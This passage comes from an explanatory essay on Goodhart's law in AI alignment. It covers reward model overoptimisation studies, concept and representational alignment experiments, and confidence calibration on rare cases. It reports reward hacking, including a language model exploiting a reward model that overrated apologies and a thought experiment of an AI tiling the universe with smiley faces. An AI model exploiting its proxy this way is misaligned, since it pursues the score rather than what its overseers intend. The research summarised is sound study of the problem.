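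Regressional Goodhart can bias a system towards unfamiliar options. Suppose a system scores a huge number of possible actions, whose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For 99 per cent of the actions, its estimates are as reliable as those for a word with 2,000 occurrences in the earlier noise calculation. The other 1 per cent are unfamiliar, and its estimates for them are only as reliable as those for a word with 20 occurrences.

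| Actions considered | Share that are unfamiliar |
| --- | --- |
| All | 1% |
| Scores above 2 | 3% |
| Scores above 3 | 11% |
| Scores above 4 | 41% |
| Scores above 5 | 86% |

Unfamiliar actions have noisier scores, so more of them get top scores by luck, even though the system has no preference for them. The more selective the system is, the more of its choices are unfamiliar. A familiar action with a score of 4 has an average true value of 3.96, while an unfamiliar one with the same score has an average true value of 2.

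That is disappointing but not dangerous, since 2 is still well above the average of 0. A standard remedy is to reduce each score according to how unreliable it is, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat. But the remedy requires knowing which scores are unreliable.

Extremal Goodhart is more serious. The proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions, but selection pushes the system into conditions where it no longer does. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that measures wind speed accurately up to its design limit and reads too low beyond it. *Embedded Agency* says that extremal Goodhart is hard to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

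Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* that the option with the highest score will usually be an extreme one that people would find bizarre. In one example, a designer wants an AI system to make people happy and trains it to recognise pictures of smiling people. A weak system can raise its score only by making people happy, but a very powerful one might fill the universe with molecular smiley faces, because smaller faces allow more of them. This is a thought experiment about systems far more powerful than today's, and it assumes that human values are too complex for anyone to write down in full.

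### Tests of the optimisation premise

Developers often train language models to score well on a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models and checked how the large one scored them.

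The scores from the large model first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's scores kept rising. When the researchers generated *n* answers and kept the one the smaller model preferred, the large model's score followed

*R* = *d* · (*α* − *β* · *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the original ones, and *α* and *β* are constants for each reward model. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back where it started at twice that distance. Noise of the simple kind in the table above could not produce this, because true value would then keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly.

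*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern in models trained against written marking criteria. On medical questions unlike those in training, the true score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 steps, then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent.

Whether optimising a proxy does damage or only gives disappointing results depends partly on the largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the effect is weak if the gap between proxy and goal follows a bell curve. If very large gaps are common enough, then among the options with the highest proxy scores, a higher score can mean a lower true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the gap is independent of the goal. A model that is nearly right about common cases but extremely wrong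 about a few unusual ones would make the dangerous kind of error.

A reward model's good average accuracy offers little protection against its errors in unusual cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation can move a model towards answers that were rare or absent in the data used to train and test the reward model. *CriticHack* (2026) found an example in robotics, where an evaluation of a reward model for images hid errors in the cases that optimisation made more common.

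However, the cases that optimisation finds need not involve rare concepts. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, a familiar concept, which the language model then exploited. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces over-optimisation to mistakes in the "tail", meaning the very best answers, which are scarce in the data whatever their subject. This evidence shows that optimisation finds a proxy's errors, but these would involve culturally specific or specialised concepts only if the errors were concentrated there.

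The amount of optimisation also matters. The premise hardly applies to a model that labels one photograph, because it is not searching through millions of options. Developers can stop optimising early. Gao and colleagues found that more training data for the reward model reduced the damage, and that a larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one.

### Concept alignment and value alignment

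The argument also assumes that a difference in concepts can lead to a difference in what a system does. In their 2023 paper, Rane and colleagues argue that models must share people's concepts before they can learn people's values, or they may make mistakes like that of the algorithm that misread Alice's trip to the fast-food restaurant. The paper also gives an upper limit on how much worse a system could perform because of such a misunderstanding:

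performance gap ≤ [*γ* · *R*_max / (1 − *γ*)²] · max ‖*T* − *T̃*‖

*R*_max is the size of the largest possible reward. *γ*, between 0 and 1, is how much the system values each later step relative to the one before. *T* describes what each action really leads to, and *T̃* describes what the person believes it leads to.

The "max" in this limit takes the largest mismatch in any situation, however rare, so one misunderstood edge case is enough to make the limit high. The limit also grows quickly as systems plan further ahead. Raising *γ* from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 110. But the limit describes the worst case, and a misunderstanding about a situation that almost never arises will usually cause a much smaller loss.

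People also make mistakes in this kind of inference. In the hardest version of the maze task, 70 per cent of participants correctly inferred the walker's preference, compared with at least 98 per cent in the other three versions.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether AI systems that share people's concepts can learn their values more safely. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate how moral each action was and how similar the actions were. Simple learning programs then chose actions and received the morality ratings as rewards. Each program used similarities from a different language model to guess how people would rate one action from their ratings of other actions.

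Programs whose similarity judgments were closer to people's chose fewer immoral actions while learning and did better on 25 actions they had not encountered during learning. The researchers had predicted mathematically that mistakes about how new actions relate to familiar ones would do more damage than mistakes about how familiar actions relate to each other, and the experimental results matched this prediction. This supports the concern about edge cases, since a system has to judge them by their resemblance to cases it knows.

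The benefit held for nine of the ten qualities the researchers tested, including fairness and honesty. The exception was how difficult an action is, where human-like similarities did not significantly improve performance on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty varies too much from person to person. All the human ratings came from English speakers in the United States, so the study does not show whether the benefit extends to distinctions that only some cultures make.

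### Human-like representations and robustness

Research on vision models provides a more direct test of whether agreement with people helps in unusual cases. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, begin with a mathematical argument. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student only by comparisons, such as "it is more like a cat than a weasel". If teacher and student disagree on a fraction *ε* of comparisons, the number the student needs is multiplied by 1/*C*, where

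*C* = 1 + *ε* · log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) · log₂(1 − *ε*)

The student needs 9 per cent more comparisons with 1 per cent disagreement than with perfect agreement, and about 34 times as many with 40 per cent disagreement. People would then find it hardest to correct a model's concepts in the areas where those concepts most need correcting. If student and teacher disagree on more than half of comparisons, learning becomes easier again, because a student who notices this can reverse the answers. The theory therefore predicts that models with middling agreement will do worst.

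Sucholutsky and Griffiths checked this prediction on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. One test used natural photographs that most models get wrong. On one measure of agreement with people, the five models that agreed most classified 60 per cent of these photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for the five closest to the average and 31 per cent for the five that agreed least. In this test, the models that agreed most with people performed best on unusual cases, but those with average agreement performed worse than those with the least.

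The study also supports the generalisation premise. Agreement on photographs of ordinary things, such as animals, predicted how well models learned from a few examples of similar photographs. It predicted learning less well for greyscale pictures of clothing, and even less well for handwritten digits. Agreement on familiar material is therefore a weaker guide to performance on unfamiliar material.

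Later evidence is mixed. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 vision models on photographs that an attacker had altered too slightly for people to notice. Average similarity to human behaviour explained at most 7 per cent of the differences in robustness, but some specific measures predicted it well, especially whether a model relied on shape or texture. However, such photographs are a peculiar kind of edge case because they look ordinary to people.

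Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, provide stronger evidence that agreement itself helps, because they changed how closely models agreed with people. They trained a model to imitate human similarity judgements, then used its judgements to retrain several vision models. Accuracy on the difficult natural photographs improved for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points. One model had placed lizards close to plants with similar colours and textures, but after retraining it placed them with other animals. Most people share these concepts, so the result provides little evidence about distinctions that only some people draw.

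### Stakes, disputed cases and expertise

Most rare cases are harmless. Hardly anyone suffers if a model gets the colour of a Belgian beer's label wrong. Removing the unstable features of GPT-2 barely affected its predictions on average, and some of the worst possible mistakes, such as driving through a red light, involve very common situations. These points don't refute the stakes premise, which requires only that mistakes be severe in some unusual cases, but they do make the frequency of a situation a poor guide to how severe a mistake in it would be. Testers would do better to list the situations in which a mistake would be severe and then compare models with people on those.

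People may also disagree with each other in edge cases, which makes 60 per cent agreement hard to interpret. If two people agreed on only 70 per cent of the edge cases in the illustration, a model at 60 per cent would be only 10 points below the human ceiling. Muttenthaler and colleagues asked people to pick the odd one out from three pictures. People agreed 89 per cent of the time when identifying the boundary of a category, but only 62 per cent when the pictures came from broadly different categories. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports a human ceiling of only about 0.39, measured by Cohen's kappa, for classifying altered photographs.

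This reduces the number of disagreements that count as errors by the model, but it does not make the remaining cases safe. Rane and colleagues (2024) point out that societies settle many disputed cases through courts and democratic government. A model that gives everyone the same answer to a disputed question bypasses that process. It would often be better for the model to say that people disagree, but a test that accepts only one right answer would penalise that response.

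Sometimes the model may be more accurate than the people it disagrees with. Large models already predict rare words better than human readers. Rane and colleagues mention AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players with a move the player said no human would have made. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that human representations may not help with problems such as protein folding, where a model should match physical laws instead.

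This is a strong objection to treating every disagreement as harm when the question is factual, but it is weaker for judgements of relevance. A model may estimate the likelihood of a rare side effect more accurately than a patient, but the patient decides whether the risk is acceptable. When a model may have more expertise than the person using it, someone who sees only that the model disagrees also can't tell whether it has detected something important or misinterpreted the situation.

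### Whether models recognise unfamiliar cases

A model that recognised unfamiliar cases could ask a person before acting. To continue the illustration, suppose the model asks about 80 of the 100 edge cases and 2 per cent of the common ones, and the person always answers correctly. It would ask 278 questions in 10,000 decisions. If the edge cases it asked about were no easier or harder than the other edge cases, and an error on an edge case did 100 times as much harm as an error on a common one, this would prevent 78 per cent of the harm. Asking the same number of questions at random would prevent less than 3 per cent.

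If the model recognised and asked about only the 60 edge cases it would have judged correctly anyway, its questions would prevent none of the edge-case harm. So its confidence needs to be lower in the cases where its concepts are weak.

Recent studies suggest that models' confidence often falls too little when their accuracy drops. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report that models are most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found that when models recommended products to users whose target products were unpopular, fewer of the recommendations existed in the shop's catalogue. On Amazon data, the share that existed fell from 52 to 28 per cent for a Mistral model and from 50 to 40 per cent for a Claude model, but the models' average stated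 confidence barely changed. Using that confidence to discard doubtful recommendations hardly helped. Across 48 combinations of model, data and settings, the typical improvement was 0.02 percentage points, and in 18 of them the remaining recommendations were worse than before.

The reliability of a model's confident answers can also vary by language. When GPT-4o worded an answer with certainty, it was wrong 11 per cent of the time in English and 18 per cent in Mandarin, according to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. Smaller Llama models were wrong much more often. Mandarin has plenty of training text, so scarcity alone is unlikely to explain the gap between Mandarin and English.

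*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare diseases, is more encouraging about larger models. It asked several open models to diagnose cases and state how confident they were. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, was far too confident, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.42 for less rare diseases to 0.73 for the rarest. But when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the model's stated confidence was higher for the right answer about 90 per cent of the time. For the smallest models, the figure was 51 to 57 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

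So the larger model's stated confidence could still help decide when to ask a person, if developers set the threshold using rare cases. A threshold based on common cases would let through too many confident mistakes. The choice of signal also matters, because the probability that the same model assigned to its own words was a good guide to whether its answers were right for less rare diseases, but for the rarest ones it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

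Even a signal that perfectly separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones can't supply missing knowledge. If a model diagnoses only 3 per cent of the rarest cases correctly and at least half the answers it gives must be right, it can answer at most 6 per cent of those cases. *One Score, Two Decisions* found that looking up information helped far more. In the tenth of cases they were most confident about, systems that began with a search were right 74 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 18 per cent for language models working alone.

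These studies measured whether answers were correct, not whether models shared people's concepts. A missing distinction may be harder to notice than a missing fact. A model that treats *plʔeŋ* as simply "a bad smell" may answer without detecting anything unfamiliar, and so would have no reason to check whether the smell attracts tigers.

Training on human judgements may help models recognise such cases. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the models' uncertainty with how long people took to answer, since people tend to hesitate over hard choices. For pictures from broadly different categories, the correlation rose from at most 0.18 before retraining to about 0.5 afterwards, as the models became less certain about choices that people found hard. For *plʔeŋ*, the same method would require judgements from Jahai speakers, because English speakers might not hesitate.
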